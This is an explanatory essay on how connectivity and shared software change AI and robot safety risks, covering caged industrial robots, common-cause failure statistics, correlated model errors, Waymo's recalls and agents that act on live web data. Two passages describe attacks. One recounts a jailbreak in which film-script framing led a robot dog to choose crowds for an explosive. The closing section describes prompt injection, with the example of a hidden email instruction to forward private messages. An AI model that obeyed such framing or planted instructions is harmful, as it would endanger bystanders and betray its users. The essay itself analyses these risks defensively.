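# Isolated, Pre-programmed Robots and Networked AI Systems: How Connectivity Changes Safety Risks

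## What isolated, pre-programmed robots are and what a network adds

A pre-programmed robot repeats movements that people specified in advance until someone rewrites them. It is isolated if it exchanges no data with other machines or outside services while it works. Robot safety practice developed around machines that were both pre-programmed and isolated. Many newer machines act on rules learned from data, and they exchange data, software or commands with computers elsewhere while in use. These networked AI systems include robotaxis (driverless taxis) and programs that have no physical body. A network connection can make machines safer because a warning or repair can reach many of them quickly, but it also introduces kinds of failure that an isolated machine cannot have.

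### The robot in the cage

A robot that welds car bodies is typical of the older, pre-programmed kind. It has a jointed arm with a welding torch at the end, a controller (the computer that drives the motors) and a teach pendant (the handheld unit used to program it). OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the US workplace-safety regulator, describes how a trained worker puts the robot into manual mode, moves the arm along its intended path and stores a series of positions on the way. In this mode the arm may travel no faster than 250 millimetres (10 inches) a second. It moves only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go or clenches the hand in fright. The worker then leaves the cell and switches the robot to automatic, and the arm goes through the stored positions in order for every car body that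 arrives.

A fence or a light curtain surrounds the arm, and the robot stops when somebody opens the fence's gate or breaks the curtain's beams. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), the first edition of the international safety standard for these machines, is based on the principles that nobody is in the safeguarded space while the robot runs automatically and that those who must go in to teach or check it face as little hazard as possible. The robot also has an emergency stop. After it is pressed, somebody must reset the circuit by hand before the arm can move again, and the reset alone must not start the arm.

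The AI safety researcher Barez (2026) gives the usual account in *AI robots can go rogue*, which is that engineers who can map an arm's path can limit its danger with a cage or a laser tripwire. OSHA calls the arm's movements predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. ISO's 1992 standard described them as "difficult to predict" because products and conditions vary, and the limits it set apply to the arm's reach, not its path. Mechanical stops, or something equally dependable, restrict how far the main joints can travel, and those limits must hold in any foreseeable failure of the robot system. By OSHA's definition, such a limiting device works independently of the robot's programs.

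So a known path helps engineers lay out the cell, but the cage protects people even if the program is wrong. It would work about as well around an arm that followed a learned rule, as long as the machine stays put and people stay out. Barez argues that nobody can build a cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges as it runs. That seems too strong for an arm fixed to a factory floor, but about right for a robot that shares a kitchen with a family. Even the humanoid robot that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026, in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, had something like a cage around it. As Barez points out, it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it.

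The whole arrangement supports four assumptions:

1. Behaviour is fixed after testing. The robot that passed its acceptance test last year is the same robot today, and an inspector can check. OSHA suggests comparing checksums, short numbers computed from the safety settings, because a different number means that somebody has changed a setting.
2. Inputs are local. What the robot does depends on the part in front of it, the sensors in its cell and the buttons on its panel.
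3. A fault harms only those nearby. OSHA wants a separate risk assessment for each robot even where two are identical, since one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.
4. A person on the spot can stop the machine. The button is within reach, and ISO requires that while a worker controls the robot from the pendant, no motion can start from anywhere else.

None of these held perfectly, even for caged robots. Swedish and Japanese studies cited by OSHA found that many robot accidents happened outside normal running, during installation, programming and repair, when people had reason to be close to the arm. In one case, a worker cleaned the reflector of a photobeam while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the arm struck the worker. In another, a worker got into a cell, probably because of poor guarding, and was pinned against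 a post by the arm. An emergency stop isn't instantaneous either, and ISO warned that nobody can determine exactly where a moving arm will come to rest. Still, in each of these accidents one machine hurt one person, and the likely causes were close to where the injury happened.

### Pre-programmed or learned, isolated or networked

The shift from old robots to new ones involves two changes that cause different problems, though people often talk about them as one.

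One change is from written behaviour to learned behaviour. A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a camera image into the label "pedestrian" or a sentence into its next word. Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside the function, often billions of them. In training, a computer runs the model on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. A robot's policy is a model that turns camera and joint-sensor readings into motor commands. Because nobody wrote its rules, engineers cannot look up the line of code that covers a child in the road. But they can copy the file of weights exactly to any number of machines, and it stays the same until somebody changes it.

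A learned model can be as fixed after testing as a welding robot's program. But testers can try only a small part of the situations the model will encounter, and its responses to the rest are hard to predict.

The other change is from isolated to networked, and it concerns where a machine's data, software and commands come from. All four combinations exist.

| | Isolated | Networked |
|---|---|---|
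| Pre-programmed | Caged welding robot: a stored path, with sensors and stop button in the cell | Conventional car with a network link: software written by people, which the maker can replace from a distance |
| Learned | Learned model running offline: for example, an arm that sorts parts by camera, with its weights on board and no link | Robotaxi: a learned driving policy, with maps, updates and human advice arriving through the network |

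The two mixed cases show which problem comes from which change. The first is a robot with an offline model. Barez and colleagues used only text prompts, with no hacking, on robots that run on foundation models, the internet-trained kind of AI behind chatbots. The robots refused a plain order to hit someone. When the researchers framed a request as dialogue for a film script, the refusals stopped, and a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places to leave an explosive device. Disconnecting the robot from the internet would presumably not have helped as long as it carried the same model on board and still took instructions, because the weakness came from what the model had learned.

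Whether a movement is safe also depends on context. Barez notes that tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a list of forbidden movements is not enough. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Alexander Robey, who worked on the same problem, says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough for older robots because their designers could anticipate most of the risks.

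The connected conventional car has the opposite profile. People wrote its software and can read it, and the car behaves the same way from day to day unless the maker sends an update. An overnight update changes the behavior of every car that accepts it by morning, without any learning by the cars, and they all share any mistakes the maker made in it.

Real machines do not always fit one category. OSHA notes that programmers can work on factory robots from remote stations, that AI lets some robots adjust their programs in response to sensor data, and that mobile robots in factories may run in fleets, meaning groups that share software and an operator. The rules also have gaps, since the current edition of the industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not cover consumer products or service robots in places open to the public. For robots among people, Barez recommends versions of two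 safeguards long used on caged robots, the limiting device and the emergency stop: zones around a person's body that a robot arm cannot enter, and a physical brake that works when the AI fails.

### From the Unimate to fleets and agents

The first successful industrial robot was the Unimate. General Motors installed one on an assembly line in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961, where it unloaded a die-casting press, according to The Henry Ford's museum entry, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. It cost $25,000, stored its program on a magnetic drum and took about an hour to teach, according to Weber (2011), in *Happy 'Big 5-0' Robot!*, and it worked nearly around the clock for more than ten years. In 1964, GM ordered 66 more for a new plant at Lordstown, Ohio. Each robot stored its program on its own drum, so a mistake in teaching one did not affect the others.

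Researchers began to separate robots from their computers in the 1990s. A University of Tokyo laboratory built small humanoids with motors and sensors in their bodies and ran the high-level software on a separate machine. Other researchers connected robots to the internet so that strangers could operate them. The handbook chapter *Networked Robots* reports that several hundred robots were online for public use by 2012.

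The term "cloud robotics" dates from 2010. *Cloud Robotics and Automation* (Goldberg and Kehoe, 2013) credits it to James Kuffner, a roboticist from Carnegie Mellon University who was then working at Google. "The cloud" means computers in distant data centres that customers reach through the internet. In *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots*, slides for a workshop that year, Kuffner (2010) pointed out that mobile broadband had become about 2,400 times faster in ten years, fast enough for a robot to hand its heavy computing to a data centre. The robot could then be cheaper and lighter and run longer on a battery. Kuffner also wanted robots to share a database of objects, a set of detailed maps, and a library of skills mined from the history of every connected robot. *Cloud Robotics Will Lead to General-Purpose Robots, Says Toyota's Kuffner* (Demaitre, 2016) reports that Kuffner, by then chief technology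 officer of the Toyota Research Institute, wished that four children who kept spilling their drinks could have passed the lesson from brain to brain instead of each learning it in turn.

Google's self-driving car project was already an example of networked robots, according to Goldberg and Kehoe, because the cars located themselves using maps and images that others had collected and updated. *Google Tasks Robots with Learning Skills from One Another via Cloud Robotics* (Arar, 2017) describes how, by January 2017, three research groups under the same parent company were letting robots pool their experience to learn skills faster.

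*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that a record 5 million robots were working in factories in 2025, up 9% from the year before. There are now also fleets of robotaxis and delivery machines, each connected to a back end, the central computers of its maker or operator.

The newest systems of this kind have no body. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, a command line or an e-mail account, checks the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or stops. A chatbot is an agent in this sense if it books a flight on the airline's site, but not if it only explains how to book one. Thousands of agents can run on copies of the same weights, so they form a fleet as much as robotaxis do. Most agents also do their work over the network,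 and they can harm anyone their tools can reach, regardless of distance.

### Five connections

*A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation* (Kehoe, Patil, Abbeel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes networked robots from isolated ones. It covers any robot that relies on data or code from a network, so that its sensing, computation and memory are not all in one standalone system. Goldberg and Kehoe describe an early example in which a robot that has to pick up an object photographs it and sends the picture to Google's recognition server. The server returns candidate objects, each with a 3D model and a set of precomputed grasps. The robot compares the models with its depth sensor's readings, works out how the object is lying and chooses the feasible grasp most likely to succeed. Afterwards it reports how the grasp went, and the result updates the models in the cloud.

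Goldberg and Kehoe grouped the uses of the cloud by what robots gain from it: libraries of data, computing power, shared experience, shared code and on-demand human help. For safety, it is more useful to group them by how the connection affects the machine, which gives a slightly different list: live data, shared learning, updates, remote services and links between machines.

Live data is information that a machine fetches at the moment of use, such as a map, a traffic report or a web page. A machine that uses live data no longer relies only on local inputs. In his slides, Kuffner promised shared maps in which somebody could publish a change and robots could use it immediately. This would help when a road has closed, but if the change were wrong, robots could act on the error, and a technician who examined one afterwards would find nothing broken.

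With shared learning, engineers train one model on the experience of many machines and return the result to all of them. The robots' behaviour can then change after testing, and a bad lesson from one machine can spread to the others. Robots in ordinary surroundings may well need shared learning despite these risks. A member of RoboEarth, a project that set out to build a common store of robot knowledge, argues in Robohub's *Robot learning in the cloud* that human environments are too complicated for any limited set of specifications, so some form of collective learning is likely to be part of any solution.

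Updates are meant to change behaviour, so they most directly challenge the assumption that a robot's behaviour is fixed. They also weaken the assumption that a fault harms only those nearby, because the same faulty version can reach every robot at once. Kuffner listed "less need for software pushes/updates" among the advantages of the cloud. This is true for the robot's owner, because if the computation runs in a data centre, the operator can change it there without sending anything to the robot. But the change still affects the behaviour of every robot that relies on it, and an inspector who compared checksums on the robot itself would not detect it.

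Remote services do part of a machine's work while it runs. The service may be a recognition server, like the one in the grasping example, or a person in a call centre who advises a stuck machine. The machine then relies on inputs from elsewhere, and one outage can affect every machine that depends on the service. People nearby also lose some control. A bystander can perhaps halt a stranded vehicle, but may need somebody in another city to move it out of the way. When an audience member asked in 2016 what happens if the network goes down, Kuffner answered that all safety-critical functions, such as balance in a walking robot, must be able to run locally. Demaitre does not quote a list of these functions, and such a list is harder to draw up for a car in traffic than for a robot that has to stay upright.

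Machine-to-machine links let robots communicate directly. Hu, Tay and Wen's *Cloud Robotics* treats these links separately from those between machines and the cloud. The distinction matters for safety because an operator who watches only the back end may never see the traffic between two robots. A delivery robot can use such a link to warn the ones behind it about ice on the pavement, but the link can also carry a false message or a worm, which is malicious code that copies itself from one system to the next without human help. A fault in one robot can then harm people beyond those nearby, and pressing that robot's stop button does not stop the robots that have already received the message or worm.

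## Why the same fault in every machine changes the size of an accident

Engineers usually install a spare so that a system can survive a breakdown. A power plant that needs one cooling pump, for example, gets two. The second pump adds less safety if both tend to fail at the same time. Whether failures happen together also matters for a thousand robotaxis that run the same program.

### Independent and common-cause failures

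Two failures are independent if the first makes the second neither more nor less likely. Suppose each of two pumps fails on a given day with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail on the same day is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or about once in 2,700 years.

In a common-cause failure, one fault or event makes several machines fail. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance as typical causes. A technician who miscalibrates one pump may well miscalibrate a second one. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such events can defeat redundancy. They trace the first guideline on modelling them to the nuclear industry, in the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

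The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put a number on the problem. It splits each unit's failures in two. A share β comes from causes that strike every unit in the group at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that strike one unit alone. For two units, the probability of a joint failure is then roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. The two pumps fail together about once in 54 years instead of once in 2,700, even though 95% of each pump's failures are independent of the other pump. A third pump would hardly help. Three independent pumps would all fail on the same day with probability one in a billion, but the shared cause disables all three at once, so the probability of losing every pump stays near 0.00005.

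The model is crude. Its main assumption is that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the documentation for another reliability program. Real causes often affect only some components. Someone also has to choose β, usually from operating records.

That is a problem for new software, which has no such records. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the model to software in digital control systems. By their definition, a common-cause failure needs a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which makes the cause affect several components at once. Two copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so the shared cause is always present. Whether the copies fail together then depends mostly on whether they receive similar inputs at about the same time.

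### From two pumps to a thousand robotaxis

A fleet differs from a pair of pumps because trouble can start before every machine has failed. The useful measures are the number of failures in a day and how much that number varies.

Take N machines that each fail on a given day with probability p. The expected number of failures is Np whether or not the failures have anything to do with each other, because averages simply add up. The variance, which measures how widely the daily count spreads around its average, does not behave so simply. Each machine contributes p(1 − p). If the machines' failures are correlated, every pair adds something as well. Write ρ for the correlation between two machines' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the machines always fail together. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each contributing ρp(1 − p), and the total is

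variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With N = 1,000, p = 0.001 and ρ = 0, the fleet has one failure a day on average, with a variance of about 1. If ρ rises to 0.05, the average stays the same but the variance rises to about 51. A correlation that would look negligible between two machines matters in this fleet because a thousand machines form almost half a million pairs.

The beta-factor model specifies what the bad days look like, which the formula does not. When p is small, ρ is almost equal to β, so both can be set to 0.05. On one day in 20,000, all 1,000 machines fail. On the other days, this fleet averages 0.95 failures, slightly fewer than the independent fleet. The rare days of total failure account for about 50 of the 51 units of variance. In the independent fleet, ten or more failures would occur on the same day only about once in 25,000 years.

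| Fleet of 1,000 machines | p | ρ | Expected failures a day | Variance | All machines fail on one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | about 1 | effectively never |
| Some shared causes | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | about 51 | once in about 55 years |
| Some shared causes, better machines | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | about 25 | once in about 110 years |

The last row is the most relevant to networked machines. Suppose an operator connects a thousand isolated machines and gives them all the same well-tested software, which halves the failure rate of each. Average harm falls by half, but the operator has also moved from the first row to the third, where all the machines can fail on the same day. Someone who tracked only average harm would miss this increase in worst-case harm.

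Whether the trade is a good one depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. A thousand breakdowns on one morning often do more than a thousand times the damage of one, so the average number of failures isn't all that matters. A city can tow one stalled car in minutes, but hundreds of them can block the streets that ambulances need. This happened on a smaller scale when robotaxis stopped during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

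### Programs written apart that still fail together

Copies of one program share its mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers developed N-version programming in the expectation that programs written by different people would not. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks rapidly as N grows.

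Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of this idea. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

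Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 125 cases. The researchers rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, well above the required 2.33.

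About half of the faults found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees at the point chosen as the vertex. The students had not copied from each other, but in a questionnaire they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Some parts are probably difficult in a way that leads different people to make the same error.

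Supporters of N-version programming objected, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had tested one small application, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and had originally concluded only that the method might still work but would be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million cases, the researchers counted 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from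 hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so using a different vendor or programming language did not remove the cause.

Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed 387 times in a million on average, and a group of three that voted failed 131 times, a cut of about two thirds. More than two thirds of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures at all. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, their figure for independent joint failures implies that an average group of three would have failed less than once in a million cases if the programs had been independent. The groups therefore failed hundreds of times more often than an engineer who assumed independence would have calculated.

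### Shared mistakes among language models

The language models behind chatbots may also share mistakes, even when they come from different companies, because those companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore get the same wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had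 different designs.

Mistakes in the answer key could inflate this measure somewhat, particularly for the best models, because good models will agree on the correct answer and the researchers will count their agreement as a shared error. The measure also captures how alike the errors are, whereas ρ measures how often two models are wrong at the same time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to measuring ρ. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli divides the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, the bracketed term in the fleet formula. By this measure, the nine judges carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges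 at the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

By the same calculation, the imaginary fleet of 1,000 machines with ρ = 0.05 is equivalent to about 20 independent machines, so an operator who watches the fleet for a day learns much less about how it can fail than the number of machines suggests.

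*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

Even a good estimate of ρ can mislead about the worst case, because ρ describes pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) examined 67 models and counted how often all of them were wrong together. On open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions, an estimate from pairwise correlations was too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed, even when the same science questions were used. A figure measured in one setting may therefore not apply to another.

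None of these studies tested a car or a robot arm, and errors in judging sentences may not resemble errors in traffic. But the studies give some reason to doubt that competition between AI companies alone will produce machines that fail at different times.

Shared errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model instead, around 20% got none. Each firm still interviewed a quarter of applicants, so checking any one firm's rejection rate would not have revealed the problem.

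### Waymo's recalls of May and June 2026

The robotaxi company Waymo recalled almost its entire US fleet twice within two months. The first recall began with a single car. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in, as ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports. On higher-speed roads, the software could slow a car for standing water without stopping it.

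The recall letter from NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that an estimated 100% of those vehicles have the defect. Both generations had the same fault, so having two generations in the fleet gave no protection. While engineers worked on a permanent repair, Waymo narrowed the weather conditions in which its cars may drive and updated their maps, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

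In June the problem was freeway construction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs and into work zones. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving but kept the cars running on surface streets, and it was still developing the fix when it filed the recall.

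All 3,800 cars had these faults, but they were unlikely to fail together because each fault did nothing until a car met the right conditions. Floods and roadworks are local, so they reach only a few cars in one city. In the terms of Shorthill and colleagues, the shared cause was complete and the coupling mechanism was weak. If a fault had depended on the date, or on a signal that all the cars receive at once, the defect rate would still have been 100%, but the outcome would have been much worse.

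Weak coupling also gives the operator time to respond. After the first car entered the water, Waymo could act across the whole fleet, which no one can do for a population of human drivers. The construction-zone incidents are less encouraging, because seven cars went wrong in San Francisco in May after six had done so in Phoenix in April. An operator can correct a fault in every car only after someone has recognised it.

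### What the crash and death records can show

Despite the recalls, Waymo's cars have a very good crash record. The company's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles driven without a person at the wheel through the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77.

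The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found a smaller but still large reduction in crashes. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers excluded duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a human driver to report, which left 64 crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The IIHS and Waymo results do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods, mileages and kinds of crash. For crashes with injuries, the reductions are almost the same, at 81% in the IIHS results and 82% in Waymo's.

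There is therefore strong evidence that the average is good, but the record contains much less about the worst case. Waymo calculates the uncertainty in its crash rates with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean (the first row of the table above, with ρ = 0). This suits ordinary collisions, since one car's crash in Phoenix has little to do with another's in Atlanta. But it does not account for a day on which a shared fault injures people across the fleet, and a few years without such a day are little evidence that the risk is low. If such events happened once every two years on average, a fleet would still have about a 5% chance of getting through six years without one. Waymo has also changed its software in that time, so the early years are weak evidence about the current version.

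Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, covering only surface streets. The June recall concerned freeway work zones, so the comparison does not measure performance on the roads where that fault appeared.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, found through a keyword search of a federal census of fatal work injuries. The search could have missed deaths whose records did not mention a robot. Even so, the count is low given that an industrial robot can kill a person with one swing of its arm.

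The records of isolated robots and networked cars cannot show which kind of machine is safer. A welding robot works behind a fence with hardly anybody near it while it moves, whereas a robotaxi spends its working day among pedestrians. Calculating a death rate for the robots would require knowing how many hours people spent within their reach. Most of those robots were also pre-programmed, so even a comparison that adjusted for exposure could not separate the effect of learned behaviour from the effect of the network.

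Waymo's comparison with human drivers has a better denominator, but it doesn't isolate the effect of connectivity either. A robotaxi differs from a human driver in its sensors, its attention and the fact that it can't be drunk, as well as in its connection to a back end, and the 82% reduction is the combined effect of all these differences. To isolate connectivity, researchers would need identical cars with the same software, some of them cut off from live maps, updates and remote help, and enough miles in each group to observe rare events. Robotaxi operators have no obvious reason to run that experiment, and withholding safety updates from some cars to create a control group would be hard to defend.

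IIHS points out that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but its competitors do not, so nobody outside those competing companies can calculate how often their cars crash per mile.

### Different software as a remedy, and its cost

If identical software is the problem, an obvious remedy is to use programs that differ from each other, as engineers have done in aircraft and railways for decades. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on separate processors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. The crew can then continue and land with backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs gave different results.

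Both arrangements work because the system can do something safe when the programs disagree. They offer no protection when both programs make the same mistake, because the comparison then finds nothing wrong. Testing cannot rule out such shared mistakes at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs that fail so rarely, and that the other arguments for assuming it are too weak.

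The traditional objection to N-version programming is cost. N independent versions cost around N times as much as one (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026), and somebody must also maintain them all. This has limited the method to a few specialised industries. Language models have made the versions cheap to write, which removes part of the objection, but it is still unclear how different the versions are.

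In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the theoretical benefit is achieved in practice. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

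Using models from different companies has limits as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models in which each checks whether a claim is true. They write the chance that both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)]√[p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' internal signals. The share of false claims that both accepted went only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula explains how this can happen. A more unusual partner lowers ρ, but if it is also less accurate, the larger error rate can cancel the benefit.

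The same trade-off applies to a whole fleet. An operator could run two unrelated programs, each on half of the cars. With the earlier numbers, and assuming no correlation between the halves, the variance drops from about 51 to about 26, and one shared fault can stop 500 cars instead of 1,000. But if the second program fails three times as often as the first, the expected number of failures doubles from one a day to two. More people would be hurt on ordinary days in exchange for protection against a rare day when many cars fail together. The operator must also test two programs, and each collects only half the experience. A staged rollout, in which a small group of machines runs an update before the rest, provides a temporary version of this diversity with fewer of these drawbacks.

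Engineers can use diversity more cheaply by applying it only where a failure would do the most damage. Knight and Leveson thought few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and expected engineers to separate the most critical functions and protect those. The caged robot's mechanical stops, which need no program, are an extreme case. A robotaxi could have a simple, separately built emergency-braking system beside its learned policy. That would not help a car that fails to recognise a closed ramp, because braking for an obstacle is a different task from determining where the car may drive. For faults of that kind, Knight and Leveson advise against relying on chance to make programs different. They suggested that software needs an equivalent of what hardware designers do, which is to study how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it.

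## Acting on live data from outside the machine

Live data can trigger a weakness shared by a whole fleet. A flooded road, like the one behind Waymo's first recall, affects only a few cars at a time, but thousands of AI agents can read the same web page within an hour. Live data also lets strangers influence a machine from a distance.

### From a question to an action

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to order printer toner from the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday. The model finished its training months ago, so its weights contain no current prices and the agent has to look them up. The request goes through five steps:

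1. Query. The model turns the request into search terms, such as the toner's part number and the city.
2. Retrieval. A search engine or shared database compares the terms with its index, ranks the matches and returns a handful of pages. The ranking largely determines what the model will see.
3. Entry into the context. The context is all the text that the model works from when it produces its next output. The agent's software copies the pages into it, after the developer's standing instructions and the manager's request.
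4. Decision. The model processes the whole context and picks a supplier.
5. Action. The model writes out an order in a fixed format, and ordinary software submits it with the company's payment details.

Retrieval-augmented generation combines retrieval with text generation. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) traces it to a May 2020 paper by researchers at Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University, and describes it as a partial remedy for the weaknesses of language models. Retrieval lets the agent use this morning's price, and a correction to the page takes effect without retraining.

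A welding arm that reads only its own joint sensors is much harder to mislead than a system that reads web pages. The arm's controller compares the angle each sensor reports with the stored angle, and the motor corrects the difference. A worn sensor can report the wrong angle, but it can only report an angle. Engineers know the possible range, so the controller can reject an impossible value, and a technician can find the faulty part on the machine. A web page can contain any text, so there is no such range to check it against, and the person who wrote it may be on another continent.

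### Wrong, outdated and machine-written pages

The most ordinary failures come from outdated or incomplete data rather than an attacker, as when a supplier's page still shows last month's price or a shared map lacks a road closure. Retrieving live data also doesn't guarantee a true answer. The publisher Dow Jones has argued in a lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity that Perplexity's retrieval system still produces false answers. Data can also cause a failure mainly because of its size, as when an oversized data file disrupted much of the internet company Cloudflare's network in November 2025.

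Engineers can attach an expiry time to each record and program the machine to ignore anything older. A short expiry time keeps out stale data but leaves the machine with nothing to act on when the connection is slow. A car can also check its map against its camera images, but the toner agent has no equivalent of a camera and can only compare one page with another.

That comparison is less useful when AI systems wrote the pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, describe a decline in two stages. AI-written pages first crowd other sources out of the search results, and then low-quality or hostile material appears among them. In their experiments with deliberately harmful pages, BM25, a standard ranking method that matches words, let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers built on language models let through less.

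The first stage may be harder to notice, because the pages can look good. Models tend to share mistakes, so an agent that finds the same claim on three AI-written pages has weaker evidence than three independent pages would provide. If the pages' errors were as correlated as those Kohli measured among nine AI judges (0.39), the three pages would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and less if they had copied from each other. Agents also publish text, which other agents then retrieve as evidence. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), earlier audits of AI search engines had not checked whether the sources these engines cite on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated.

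### Why a web page can give orders

An attacker can plant a false fact, such as an invented price, which misleads an AI system as an innocent mistake would, except that the attacker chose it for its effect. An attacker can also plant an instruction in the material the system reads, causing it to act as if its user had asked for something else. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model, gives the example of an e-mail containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's private messages. An agent asked only to summarise the inbox might follow it.

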